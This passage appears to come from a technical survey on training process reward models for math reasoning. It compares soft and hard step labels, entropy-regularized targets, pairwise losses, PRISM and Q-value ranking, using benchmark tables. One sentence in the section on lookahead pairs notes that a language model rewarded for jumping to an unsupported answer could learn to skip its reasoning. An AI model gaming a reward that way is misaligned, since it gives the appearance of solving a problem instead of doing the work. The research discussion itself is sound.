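The selection of problems may also have favored soft labels. Luo and colleagues ran 32 rollouts on each problem and dropped the problems that their model solved in all or none of them. The remaining problems are more likely to contain steps with intermediate success rates, where soft and hard labels differ most.

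Soft labels did better in several studies of problems that combine text and images. *MM-PRM* (2025) compared training on soft labels with training on any-success labels, using six ways of combining step scores on MM-K12, a set of school mathematics problems. Soft labels gave higher accuracy under all six, by 0.6 to 9.4 points. Averaging the step scores, for example, gave 43.0% accuracy with soft labels and 34.4% with any-success labels. *PRM-BAS* (2025) reports an advantage for soft labels in best-of-N and in a step-by-step search. *Progressive Multimodal Reasoning via Active Retrieval* (2024) found one on MathVista, another test with images.

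### Why hard labels won after filtering

Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in two stages. They first collected about 500,000 problems, sampled six to eight solutions to each from Qwen models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and ran eight rollouts from every step. In best-of-8, the PRM trained on hard labels averaged 65.5% and the one trained on soft labels averaged 64.4%, both below the 66.2% from majority voting. On ProcessBench, both PRMs had an average F1 of 40.2, and their scores differed by at most 0.6 points on each of its four parts.

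In the second stage they built a set of three million training examples and again saw no significant difference between the two PRMs. They then had a judge model check the solutions and kept only the 1.5 million examples where the judge and the rollouts agreed on the location of the first error. Both PRMs improved on the filtered data, but the hard-label PRM scored much higher on both tests.

The researchers give two reasons. Soft labels below 1 on correct steps blur the distinction the PRM is supposed to learn, and eight rollouts give only a crude estimate of the success probability. They think label noise hid the difference before filtering.

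The filter suggests a more specific explanation. In every example that passes it, each step before the first error has at least one successful rollout and the judge's approval, while the first wrong step has no successful rollouts. That wrong step is labeled 0 in both versions of the data and no later steps remain, so the two versions differ only on steps the judge considers correct. On those steps, the hard label is always 1, but the soft label can be as low as 0.125.

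Before filtering, soft labels are better than hard labels on wrong steps with lucky rollouts, but worse on correct steps that are hard to finish from. The filter removes the wrong steps with lucky rollouts and keeps the hard correct steps, so only the disadvantage remains. For example, it would discard the seven-step solution, because the any-success rule puts the first error at step 5 and an accurate judge would put it at step 4. It would keep a correct step with two successes out of eight, whose soft target of 0.25 is closer to the target for an error than to the target for an easy correct step.

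The filter selects for correctness, and ProcessBench tests for it. A soft label of 0.25 may be an excellent estimate of the success probability, but neither the filter nor the benchmark measures that. Luo and colleagues' results are compatible with this account because their data was not filtered this way and still contained lucky successes on wrong steps.

The change of loss adds a second uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues describe cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones, and they give no other loss for the filtered experiment. The soft-label PRM may have performed worse partly because training with squared error corrects confident mistakes more slowly. Separating the effect of the labels from that of the loss would require two missing runs on the same filtered data, one using soft labels with cross-entropy and the other using hard labels with squared error.

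The aggregation rule may also have contributed to the 1.1-point best-of-8 gap in the first stage. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the step scores. If the success probability in a correct solution rises from 0.3 through 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to 1, the product is 0.09 for an ideal soft-label classifier and 0.94 for an ideal any-success classifier. The soft-label product is low because it still includes the uncertainty of the early steps, even though the last step is certain to be right. Zhang and colleagues later compared aggregation rules and found that the last step's score worked better than the product for PRMs trained on rollouts.

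### The same loss for both labels

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide a cleaner comparison in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*. They trained PRMs on soft and hard labels from the same rollouts, using cross-entropy for both, and scored each solution by its worst step.

The ideal score under the any-success rule, $1-(1-q)^K$, always rises with $q$. Because a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, a solution whose worst step has a higher success probability than another's also has a higher ideal score under either kind of label. Perfect classifiers trained on soft and hard labels would therefore pick the same solution every time, so any difference in the experiment has to come from imperfect learning.

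The hard and soft labels make different distinctions easy to learn. With eight rollouts, the hard label maps success probabilities between 0 and 0.2 to scores from 0 to 0.83, and probabilities above 0.4 to scores from 0.98 to 1. A network trained on it mainly learns to distinguish hopeless steps from ones with a small chance of success. A network trained on the soft label has to reproduce differences across the whole range, including those between good and very good steps, which seldom affect which solution has the worst step.

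The table gives the best-of-32 accuracy of 8-billion-parameter PRMs, with standard deviations over five repetitions. The last column is for ER-PRM, the entropy-regularized target that the researchers propose. In the first four rows, the solutions come from the same model as the rollouts. In the fifth, the PRM trained on DeepSeek's rollouts scores solutions from a stronger model.

| Model writing the solutions | Test | Soft label | Hard label | ER-PRM |
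|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | GSM8K | 88.3 ± 0.3 | 88.8 ± 0.3 | 89.3 ± 0.3 |
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | MATH, 500 problems | 38.8 ± 0.7 | 39.8 ± 0.6 | 40.5 ± 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 88.9 ± 0.4 | 88.7 ± 0.6 | 89.2 ± 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | MATH, 500 problems | 51.2 ± 0.9 | 52.5 ± 0.5 | 53.1 ± 0.5 |
| OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | MATH, 500 problems | 68.8 ± 0.7 | 69.6 ± 0.7 | 70.3 ± 0.4 |

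Hard labels are ahead of soft ones in four rows out of five, by at most 1.3 points. The pattern was similar when the researchers used the PRMs to select training data. For each problem, the PRM picked the best of 16 solutions, and the language model that wrote them was then trained on the selected solutions. On MATH, hard labels gave 31.5% against 30.4% for soft labels with Mistral, and 43.8% against 42.8% with DeepSeek. On GSM8K, each kind of label was ahead once, by half a point. With the loss held fixed and no filter, hard labels have a small advantage on the harder problems, much smaller than the gap Luo and colleagues measured in favor of soft labels.

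Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained a regression version of each PRM, which outputs a score directly instead of the probability of a label token. Its best-of-N accuracy was lower than the token version's for all three kinds of target, with the largest gap on MATH. This makes it more plausible that squared error hurt the performance of the soft-label PRM in the Qwen experiments. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the regression version treated each step as a separate training example, while the token version learned from all steps of a solution together. The researchers suspect that this difference caused the gap.

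### Targets between soft and hard

The entropy-regularized target comes from a standard set-up in reinforcement learning. A language model $\pi$ earns a reward $r$ of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and pays a penalty for moving away from the initial model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r-\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right]$$

A large $\eta$ makes the penalty weak. The best model under this objective multiplies the initial probability of each solution by $e^{\eta r}$ and normalizes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues define the reward of an unfinished solution so that the same rule holds for its first few steps, which means averaging $e^{\eta r}$ over all the ways in which the initial model might finish it. For a step with success probability $q$, the average is $1-q+qe^{\eta}$, and the target is

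$$r_t=\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\left(1-q+qe^{\eta}\right)$$

In practice they estimate $q$ from 16 rollouts of the initial model, so the new target takes no more compute than a soft label. The target approaches the success rate as $\eta$ goes to 0 and the any-success label as $\eta$ goes to infinity.

| Success rate | Soft label | Target at η = 2 | Target at η = 10 | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
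| 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1 |

The formula raises the targets of difficult but correct steps, which answers part of the complaint about soft labels. It also keeps the target of a wrong step with one lucky rollout below 1, but this protection is weak at $\eta=10$, where such a step still gets 0.79. Unlike the plain success rate, the target is biased because the logarithm is nonlinear. The average target over many batches of rollouts is somewhat below the value for the true $q$, by an amount that depends on the number of rollouts.

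ER-PRM had the highest accuracy in every row of the table above, but its lead over hard labels was only 0.5 to 0.7 points. Unlike the two simpler labels, it also has a parameter to tune, $\eta$. The main experiments used $\eta=2$ for the Mistral data and $\eta=10$ for the DeepSeek data. In a sweep from 0.1 to 15, the best values were 1 or 2 for MATH and 15 for GSM8K. The sweep measured accuracy on the same test problems as the main results, so part of the small lead could come from tuning. The clearer finding is that $\eta=0.1$, which gives almost the plain success rate, did relatively badly on both datasets.

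### More rollouts for uncertain steps

*From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi et al., 2025) keeps the soft label and the cross-entropy loss but varies the number of rollouts per step to estimate the label more accurately. Adaptive Monte Carlo Search (AMCS), the method it introduces, starts with six rollouts per step and sorts them into three groups by length and by how confidently the model generated them. It then computes a confidence interval for each group's success rate and continues sampling until the intervals are narrow enough or the step has used 32 rollouts.

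Steps with an estimated success rate between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 rollouts on average, and steps below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven. This allocation makes the errors in the estimates nearly equal. The standard deviation is about 0.11 both for a step with $q=0.5$ and 20 rollouts and for a step with $q=0.1$ and seven. With eight rollouts for every step, it would be 0.18 at $q=0.5$ and 0.11 at $q=0.1$.

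The grouping affects only when the sampling stops. To get the final label, AMCS weights each group's success rate by the group's share of the rollouts:

$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\cdot\frac{s_j}{n_j}=\frac{\sum_j s_j}{n}$$

Here $s_j$ of the $n_j$ rollouts in group $j$ succeeded, and $n$ is the total number of rollouts. The group sizes cancel, leaving the ordinary success rate.

Ma and colleagues argue that soft cross-entropy preserves information about uncertainty because targets near 0.5 produce weaker gradients. The gradient is at most 0.5 for a target of 0.5, compared with 1 for a target of 0 or 1. But a success rate near 0.5 does not imply an unreliable estimate. 3 successes out of 6 and 16 out of 32 give the same target and the same gradient, although the second estimate is much more reliable. Multiplying each step's loss by its number of rollouts would account for this difference, and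 is equivalent to treating each rollout as a separate training example.

Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM on about 200,000 solutions labelled this way and tested it in best-of-4 selection on four sets of competition problems. They compared it with a Qwen PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K and with a Math-Shepherd PRM built on Mistral. The table shows the average accuracy.

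| Model writing the solutions | AMCS | PRM800K | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.4 | 20.9 | 20.0 |
| Phi-4-mini-Instruct | 27.2 | 25.2 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.0 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 31.7 | 30.9 | 30.2 |

The gains over the better of the two rivals range from 0.8 to 3.3 points, but they are weak evidence about the effect of the loss, because the three PRMs learned from different solutions as well as different labels, and the experiment includes no hard-label version of the AMCS data. According to the paper, the training problems came from GSM8K and the 500-problem MATH subset, which is also one of the four test sets. On the other three test sets, the lead over PRM800K with Llama's solutions was 5.0, 1.6 and 0.4 points, and the 5.0-point lead amounts to three problems out of 60.

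### Predicting correctness and success separately

Whether the training labels are soft, hard or in between, the PRM's single output is used both to judge whether a step is correct and to predict whether the solution will reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues encountered a conflict between these uses when they guided a search with their filtered, hard-label PRMs. At each step, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed eight continuations and the PRM chose one. With the 72-billion-parameter PRM, this search averaged 66.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 66.5% for best-of-8 with an outcome reward model of the same size. The researchers note that the step most likely to be correct may not be the one most likely to lead to the answer, and they propose combining the two kinds of prediction.

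A network can do this with two outputs per step, $p_t^{\text{corr}}$ for correctness and $p_t^{\text{succ}}$ for the success probability. If $c_t$ is a correctness label from a person or a judge, a natural loss is

$$\ell_t=\text{CE}\left(c_t,\,p_t^{\text{corr}}\right)+\lambda\,\text{CE}\left(\tfrac{k_t}{K},\,p_t^{\text{succ}}\right)$$

where $\text{CE}$ is binary cross-entropy with the label first and the score second, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second task. For the sign slip in step 4, the targets would be 0 and 0.125. For a correct step with two successes out of eight they would be 1 and 0.25, so the low success rate would no longer count against its correctness. The extra cost is in the labels, since the first output needs a person or a judge and the second needs rollouts. A solution that has only one kind of label can still train the corresponding output. Multiplying the two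 outputs would not in general give the probability that a step is correct and also leads to the right answer, because correct steps succeed more often than wrong ones and the two events are not independent.

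## Pairwise losses on alternative next steps

Cross-entropy and squared error train a PRM to output the right number for each step. A search that has to choose among several candidate next steps mainly needs their order, and a pairwise loss trains that order directly. Take two steps $a$ and $b$ that continue the same prefix, with $a$ the better one, and let $z_a$ and $z_b$ be their raw scores. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, gives each item a strength, here $e^z$. The probability that $a$ beats $b$ is $a$'s share of the total strength:

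$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{e^{z_a}+e^{z_b}}=\sigma(z_a-z_b)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\ell_{\text{BT}}=-\log\sigma(z_a-z_b)$$

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this as the standard way to train a reward model on human preferences between whole responses. A pairwise PRM applies it to steps. Writing $d$ for $z_a-z_b$, the gradients are

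$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{BT}}}{\partial z_a}=-\sigma(-d), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{BT}}}{\partial z_b}=\sigma(-d)$$

Training on the pairwise loss raises the better step's raw score and lowers the worse step's, with gradients of equal size. That size is close to 1 when the worse step scores much higher, 0.5 when the scores are tied, and close to 0 when the better step scores much higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes this loss as logistic regression on score differences.

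In the running example, step 4 turned −2x into 2x. A correct alternative after the same three steps would be x² − 8x + 5 = −2x. The published classifier gave the wrong step 0.628. Suppose it had given the correct one 0.700. The raw scores would differ by 0.324, the modelled probability that the correct step is preferred would be 0.58, and each raw score would have a gradient of magnitude 0.42. Cross-entropy would lower the wrong step's raw score with a gradient of magnitude 0.628 and raise the correct step's with one of 0.300.

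### What the loss leaves undetermined

Adding a constant $c(h)$ to the raw score of every step that follows a prefix $h$ does not change the pairwise loss, because the constant cancels in the difference between two scores. The table shows the example with both raw scores shifted by the same amount.

| Shift | Correct step | Wrong step | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.104 | 0.078 | 0.544 |
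| 0 | 0.700 | 0.628 | 0.544 |
| +3 | 0.979 | 0.971 | 0.544 |

A threshold of 0.5 rejects both steps in the top row and accepts both in the other two rows. The constant can also differ between prefixes, so with this loss alone, a score of 0.7 may mean different things after two different prefixes.

This freedom can be useful with rollout labels, where a correct step on a hard problem may have a success rate of 0.2 and a wrong step on an easy problem 0.4. A pointwise model has to learn how hard each problem is to fit both numbers, while a pairwise model can ignore difficulty and learn what distinguishes the two candidates.

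Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analysed this trade-off by comparing regression on rewards with regression on reward differences, for rewards that combine a part depending on the action with an offset depending only on the context. Taking differences removes the error from the offset but can make the estimates noisier when the data contain few informative comparisons. In a synthetic test without an offset, pointwise regression chose better actions in every instance. In a test on language-model responses, the pairwise method was clearly better for all three sources of reward once each training prompt had at least 64 labelled responses. But search trees for PRM training often have only a handful of siblings per prefix. The theory is also limited to squared error, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley-Terry loss.

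### Pairs from search trees and complete responses

OmegaPRM's search tree already contains alternative steps after the same prefix, each with a success rate. To turn the success rates $p$ and $q$ of two siblings into a pairwise target, Luo and colleagues imagine one rollout from each. The step with rate $p$ wins outright if its rollout succeeds and the other fails. If both succeed or both fail, each step gets half the credit:

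$$\tau = p(1-q)+\tfrac12\big[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\big]=\frac{1+p-q}{2}$$

For $p=0.75$ and $q=0.25$, an outright win has probability 0.5625 and a tie has probability 0.375. Counting a tie as half a win gives a target of $0.5625+0.1875=0.75$. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between this target and $\sigma(d)$, and the minimum is at $d=\ln 3\approx 1.10$. The formula applies when both steps have at least one successful rollout. If only one does, the preference is clear without it.

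Splitting the ties makes the score gap smaller. An ideal pointwise classifier would give these two steps raw scores of $\ln 3$ and $-\ln 3$, which are 2.20 apart. Discarding the ties would give a target of $0.5625/(0.5625+0.0625)=0.9$, which also corresponds to a gap of 2.20. Scores also can't always meet all the split targets at once. With success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, each neighbouring pair has a target of 0.7. Scores that meet those two targets give the outer pair a probability of about 0.84 instead of its target of 0.9, so the trained scores have to be a compromise.

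In *MASPRM*, Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2025) used siblings in a system where several language-model agents solve a problem by exchanging messages, and each message counts as a step. They ran a Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends promising branches and updates their estimated values, and paired any two siblings with different values, preferring the one with the higher value however small the gap. If each value came from eight independent rollouts, two steps that each had a success probability of 0.5 would get different values in 80% of cases, and the resulting preference would be arbitrary. OmegaPRM's target for such a pair would usually stay fairly close to 0.5.

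Yazdani and colleagues chose a ranking loss because their search uses the scores to rank candidates. When they compared output heads in the same tree search, the Bradley-Terry version was the best process model on all four test sets, at both model sizes.

Tasks such as writing and chat have no known answer to check a rollout against, so *OpenPRM* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) starts from existing reward models that score whole responses. It samples 64 responses to each prompt, splits them into sentences and merges similar sentences into shared nodes of a tree. Each node's value is the average reward of the responses that pass through it, and competing branches form the training pairs.

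A reward model trained on process pairs from these trees scored 91.1 on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, while one trained on pairs of whole responses scored 88.4. Both versions used the Bradley-Terry loss, so the gain comes from the pairs. The merged sentences are similar but not always identical, so the two sides of a pair can have differently worded prefixes. Using an identical prefix on both sides gave a slightly lower score, 90.8, even though the constant cancels exactly only when the prefixes are identical.

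### Pairs from human labels

The pairs can also come from human labels. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, introduced PRISM, which retrains an existing PRM on comparisons. They formed about 26,000 pairs from steps in PRM800K that share a prefix but have different labels. They also added "temporal lookahead" pairs, in which the winner is the actual next step and the loser is a later step from the same solution. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs without new annotation.

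A later step can be correct and still be labeled the worse option in such a comparison. In a corrected version of the running example, the line after x − 4 = √(11 − 2x) squares both sides, and x² − 6x + 5 = 0 comes a few lines later. A solver could reasonably skip straight to that later equation. It follows from the prefix, so it is correct, and its success rate is probably higher because less work remains. The lookahead label therefore conflicts with both correctness and chance of success, which step labels usually record.

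The case for such negatives is stronger when the step skips more of the reasoning. Writing "x = 5" directly after the problem statement gives the right answer without any support, and a language model rewarded for doing so could learn to skip its reasoning. A pairwise label is also weaker than a hard label of 0, because it only ranks the premature step below the actual next one. That ranking is often defensible even if the premature step is true. But the method doesn't distinguish unsupported leaps from harmless shortcuts, so a PRM trained this way may penalize concise solutions.

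PRISM also discards many pairs before training. It drops every pair that the original classifier ranks in the wrong order, then bins the rest by the difference between the classifier's scores for the two steps. Training proceeds from large differences to small ones. The bins for the main experiments start at a difference of 0.1 and contain 12,000 of the original pairs, or 132,000 with lookahead. Agrawal and colleagues regard the discarded pairs as too difficult to learn from reliably. Because PRISM drops the misranked pairs, it mostly widens score differences that already have the right sign, and any correction of the classifier's ranking errors has to come from generalization.

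### When only the difference matters

The argument for PRISM's loss starts from policy training, where the PRM's scores serve as rewards for a language model under the same penalized objective that led to the ER-PRM target. If $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the scores of two steps after the same prefix, the optimal model $\pi^*$ is related to the initial model $\pi_0$ by

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\;e^{\eta(r_a-r_b)}$$

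A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two steps' scores. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a correct step scored 0.85 and a subtly wrong one scored 0.80. These scores already rank the steps correctly, but cross-entropy still pushes the wrong step's score hard towards 0. They argue that this can suppress valid reasoning that the two steps share. In a simulation with two identical networks trained on the same pairs, the network trained with the pairwise loss was more accurate on pairs with nearly equal scores.

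A search that always takes the highest-scoring next step only needs the scores to be in the right order, but in policy training the size of the gap matters too. At $\eta=10$, the gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds in favour of the correct step by 1.65. If the initial model was three times as likely to write the wrong step as the correct one, the trained model would still be more likely to write the wrong step.

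The formula also covers only a single choice after one prefix. Policy training on whole solutions combines scores from many prefixes, so a solution can score higher by reaching a prefix with a high constant $c(h)$. Beam search also pools the continuations of several partial solutions and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so continuations of a prefix with a high constant can displace those of other prefixes.

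*Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) warns that a model trained only on preferences may be unable to compare "cousin" steps, which are at the same depth but have different prefixes. In its beam-search experiments, the best scorer combined a loss on differences between steps with a squared error on each step's value. The squared error puts the values on a common scale.

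MASPRM's results suggest that the problem can be mild in practice. Beam search with one partial solution compares only siblings, while a beam of three also compares cousins. The 7-billion-parameter scorer learned only from sibling pairs, but it beat a ranking by the agents' own likelihoods by an average of 13.4 points with a beam of one and 12.9 with a beam of three. The loss allows a different arbitrary constant for each prefix, but one network scores every prefix, and it evidently learned features that carry over from one to another.

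### PRISM's results on PRMBench

Agrawal and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored highest among the PRMs in the PRMBench comparison described earlier. It accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps. They attribute such leniency partly to unbalanced training data, such as PRM800K, where 73.1% of steps are correct. They consider accepting a wrong step worse than rejecting a correct one, partly because it limits what best-of-N can achieve. The table shows the results of further training, as percentages except for the PRMScore.

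| Further training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 4.3 | 65.5 |
| Pairwise, 12,000 pairs | 61.1 | 7.1 | 67.0 |
| Pairwise, 12,000 pairs, easy pairs first | 60.6 | 7.2 | 67.3 |
| Pointwise, 132,000 augmented examples | 67.0 | 6.0 | 65.6 |
| PRISM (pairwise, 132,000 pairs, easy pairs first) | 47.1 | 12.7 | 68.0 |

Pairwise training on 12,000 pairs changed the false-positive rate, the share of wrong steps accepted, more than pointwise training on eleven times as much data. This comparison somewhat disadvantages the pointwise loss, which has to treat every true but premature step as wrong in itself. A fairer test used the same positive and negative steps for both losses. The false-positive rate fell to 67.3% with the pointwise loss and 61.8% with the pairwise loss, so balancing the data did not by itself produce the larger drop. The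 results of this test don't include the share of correct steps rejected, so they don't show whether the pairwise loss also rejected more correct steps.

Most of the rise in PRMScore came from simplicity, the part of the benchmark that covers redundant and circular steps. Its average rose from 52.1 to 59.7 by the end of the last round of training, while the average for soundness was 71.0 before and after. The largest single gain, from 55.0 to 66.0, was on circular reasoning. Most of that gain came from training on the 12,000 original pairs, which raised the score to 63.2, rather than from the lookahead pairs, which penalize steps that appear too early.

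### Better ranking or lower scores?

A classifier can accept fewer wrong steps by giving every step a lower score. PRISM's false-positive rate fell by 22 points, but the share of correct steps it rejected tripled. Raising the original classifier's threshold might have achieved some of the same effect.

A rough calculation shows how much of the change in error rates a different threshold could explain. If, after some rescaling, the scores of correct and wrong steps follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the distance between their means, in standard deviations, measures how well the classifier separates them at any threshold. The error rates in the table imply a distance of 1.21 for the original classifier, 1.19 for pairwise training on 12,000 pairs, 1.11 for the pointwise version and 1.21 for PRISM. Under this assumption, raising the original threshold until the classifier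 rejected 12.7% of correct steps would have reduced its false-positive rate to about 47%, the same as PRISM's. The PRMScore depends on the same decisions, so much of its increase might also have come from the threshold.

The normal distributions are only an approximation, but Agrawal and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They plot the two error rates against each other over a range of thresholds and report a better trade-off for PRISM, which suggests that the ranking did improve. However, they do not give the two classifiers' false-positive rates when both reject the same share of correct steps. That comparison would be a better main result than the 22-point drop at a fixed threshold.

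The proof that pairwise training gives fewer false positives at any fixed acceptance rate for correct steps assumes that, compared with cross-entropy, pairwise training raises the scores of all correct steps and lowers those of all wrong steps by the same amount. Under that assumption, PRISM would have rejected fewer correct steps than the original classifier at the same threshold. It rejected more, so the proof doesn't apply to this case.

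The form of the loss may explain why the scores fell. PRISM defines its scores as lying between 0 and 1 and applies the loss to their difference, $m=p_a-p_b$. The gradients with respect to the raw scores are then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_a}=-\sigma(-m)\,p_a(1-p_a), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_b}=\sigma(-m)\,p_b(1-p_b)$$

With bounded scores, training no longer pushes the two steps equally hard. If a lenient classifier gives the correct step 0.95 and the wrong one 0.60, training pushes the wrong step down five times as hard as it pushes the correct step up. This may also lower the scores of correct steps that resemble the wrong one. Bounded scores also leave less freedom to add a constant to the scores, because the loss is lowest when every correct step scores 1 and every wrong step scores 0.

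A second classifier, ReasonEval-7B, changed in a similar way. It originally accepted 78.8% of wrong steps and rejected 4.5% of correct ones. After PRISM training, it accepted 61.7% of wrong steps and rejected 13.6% of correct ones. By the same rough calculation, a higher threshold alone would have reduced the share of wrong steps accepted to 58%, so the retraining may have done no better here than raising the threshold.

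PRISM training brought little benefit on ProcessBench. After three rounds, the Qwen classifier's F1 rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on GSM8K but fell from 77.2 to 77.0 on MATH. It also fell on both Olympiad-level parts, from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench and from 66.1 to 64.8 on Omni-MATH. On OlympiadBench, the classifier found the first error in 58.5% of flawed solutions, up from 54.6%, but passed 72.6% of correct ones, down from 85.5%.

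### Search and policy training with PRISM

The results in search are more favourable. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of up to 22% in guided beam search and up to 33% in best-of-N. The tests covered 100 problems from MATH, the AIME 2024 competition and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The gains were largest when a Llama model, rather than a Qwen model, wrote the solutions.

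These gains are hard to attribute to better ranking alone, because the final answer was chosen by a weighted vote. For each distinct answer, the researchers added up the scores of all the solutions that reached it, then picked the answer with the highest total. The outcome depends on the level of the scores as well as their order. If a PRM gives nearly every solution a score close to 1, the result is almost an ordinary majority vote. Lower and more widely spread scores give the PRM more influence, even if the ranking is the same. The main comparison was with the original classifier, so the search results also don't separate the effect of the pairwise loss from that of the additional data.

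The researchers used each PRM to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of solutions to each problem and rewards each one relative to the group's average. The table gives the policy's accuracy after training with each PRM.

| Test | Original PRM | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.16 | 42.53 |
| AMC | 3.61 | 9.64 |
| MATH, 500 problems | 14.20 | 15.80 |
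| Minerva | 6.25 | 5.88 |
| Olympiad | 5.04 | 4.00 |
| AIME | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The gain on GSM8K is large. On AMC, the number of correct answers rose from 3 to 8 out of 83, and on MATH it rose by eight out of 500. Both gains could be noise, as could the drops in accuracy on Minerva and Olympiad. The evidence for a better policy therefore comes mainly from the grade-school problems in GSM8K, and without repeated training runs it is unclear how much of even that gain would recur.

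### Good ranking with poor step accuracy

A pairwise model can put every pair of alternatives in the right order and still misclassify many steps. The scores below are invented.

| Prefix | Correct step | Wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Hard problem | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The model ranks both pairs correctly, but at a threshold of 0.5 it accepts the wrong step on the easy problem and rejects the correct step on the hard one, so its step accuracy is 50%. A threshold between 0.80 and 0.95 gets three of the four steps right. No threshold gets all four, because the wrong step on the easy problem scores higher than the correct step on the hard one.

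This complicates the OmegaPRM comparison, in which the pairwise PRM classified fewer steps correctly than the soft-label PRM. The PRMs had to classify each step by itself, so the test penalized the pairwise model for any errors in its constants, which its loss had never trained. The experiment did not measure how often each PRM preferred the better of two siblings, which would have been a fairer test of what the pairwise loss is meant to teach. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that benchmarks based on finding the first error are a poor match for how reinforcement learning uses PRM scores.

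PRISM avoids the worst of this problem because it starts from a classifier that cross-entropy has already given a roughly common scale. A PRM trained on pairs from the beginning needs some other source for that scale. Choosing a new threshold on a small labelled set can correct a constant that is the same everywhere, but not one that varies with the prefix. When the steps in each pair also have labels of their own, a pointwise term can supply the missing information:

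$$\ell=-\log\sigma(z_a-z_b)+\lambda\big[\text{CE}(y_a,p_a)+\text{CE}(y_b,p_b)\big]$$

Here $y_a$ and $y_b$ are the steps' own labels, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly they constrain the scores. If $\lambda$ is small, the classifier learns mostly from the comparison, but if it is large and the labels are success rates, the classifier must again fit each problem's difficulty.

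## Ranking the steps of one solution by Q-value

A pairwise loss on alternative steps needs several continuations of the same prefix, which many training sets, including Math-Shepherd, don't have. The Process Q-value Model (PQM) (Li and Li, ICLR 2025) instead compares the steps within a single solution, using a loss that trains their scores to follow a particular order. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) notes that most PRMs still classify each step separately with cross-entropy, and cites PQM as the ranking alternative.

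### From success probabilities to an order

Suppose a language model, called the policy, finishes a solution from step $t$ and reaches the right answer with probability $q_t$. Li and Li define the Q-value of the step as the log-odds of that probability:

$$Q_t=\sigma^{-1}(q_t)=\ln\frac{q_t}{1-q_t}$$

"Q-value" is the reinforcement learning term for the expected benefit of taking an action in a given situation. Here $Q_t$ is the log-odds of success, which can be any real number, so a PRM's raw score can serve as $Q_t$. A success probability of 0.5 gives $Q=0$, 0.75 gives 1.10 and 0.125 gives −1.95. A success rate of exactly 0 or 1 gives an infinite $Q$, so success rates estimated from rollouts would make awkward regression targets. PQM avoids this because its loss needs only hard labels and a ranking of the steps.

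The order comes from two assumptions about an ideal policy. After a correct prefix, its next step is much more likely to be correct than wrong. The policy is also more likely to reach the right answer from a correct prefix than from a wrong one.

The rest is averaging. The success probability before a step is the average of the success probabilities after it, weighted by how often the policy takes each possible step. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the next step is wrong, $g$ the success probability after a correct next step and $b$ the success probability after a wrong one. Then $q_t=(1-\varepsilon)g+\varepsilon b$, which gives

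$$g-q_t=\varepsilon(g-b), \qquad q_t-b=(1-\varepsilon)(g-b)$$

Since $g$ is larger than $b$, a correct step raises the success probability and a wrong step lowers it. The changes differ in size. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, a wrong step lowers the probability 19 times as far as a correct step raises it. After an error, the policy still has some chance of recovering at the next step, and each further wrong step uses up one of those chances. Li and Li combine these results into one order for the whole solution:

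$$Q_{\text{last wrong}}<\dots<Q_{\text{first wrong}}\ll Q_0<Q_{\text{first correct}}<\dots<Q_{\text{last correct}}$$

Here $Q_0$ is the problem's starting value, the log-odds that the policy solves the problem before it has written any steps.

### How far the order holds

A policy that never errs has $\varepsilon=0$, so $g=q_t$ and every correct step has the same value. Correct steps are therefore strictly ordered only if the policy sometimes errs, which is odd for an ideal policy. Likewise, wrong steps are ordered only if the policy sometimes recovers.

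A policy that errs on 5% of its steps and never recovers would start a seven-step problem with a success probability of 0.70. The probability would rise to 0.74, 0.77 and 0.81 after the first three correct steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would start at 0.993 and rise to 0.994 after one correct step. Each correct step would still raise the probability, but by too little to detect with any practical number of rollouts.

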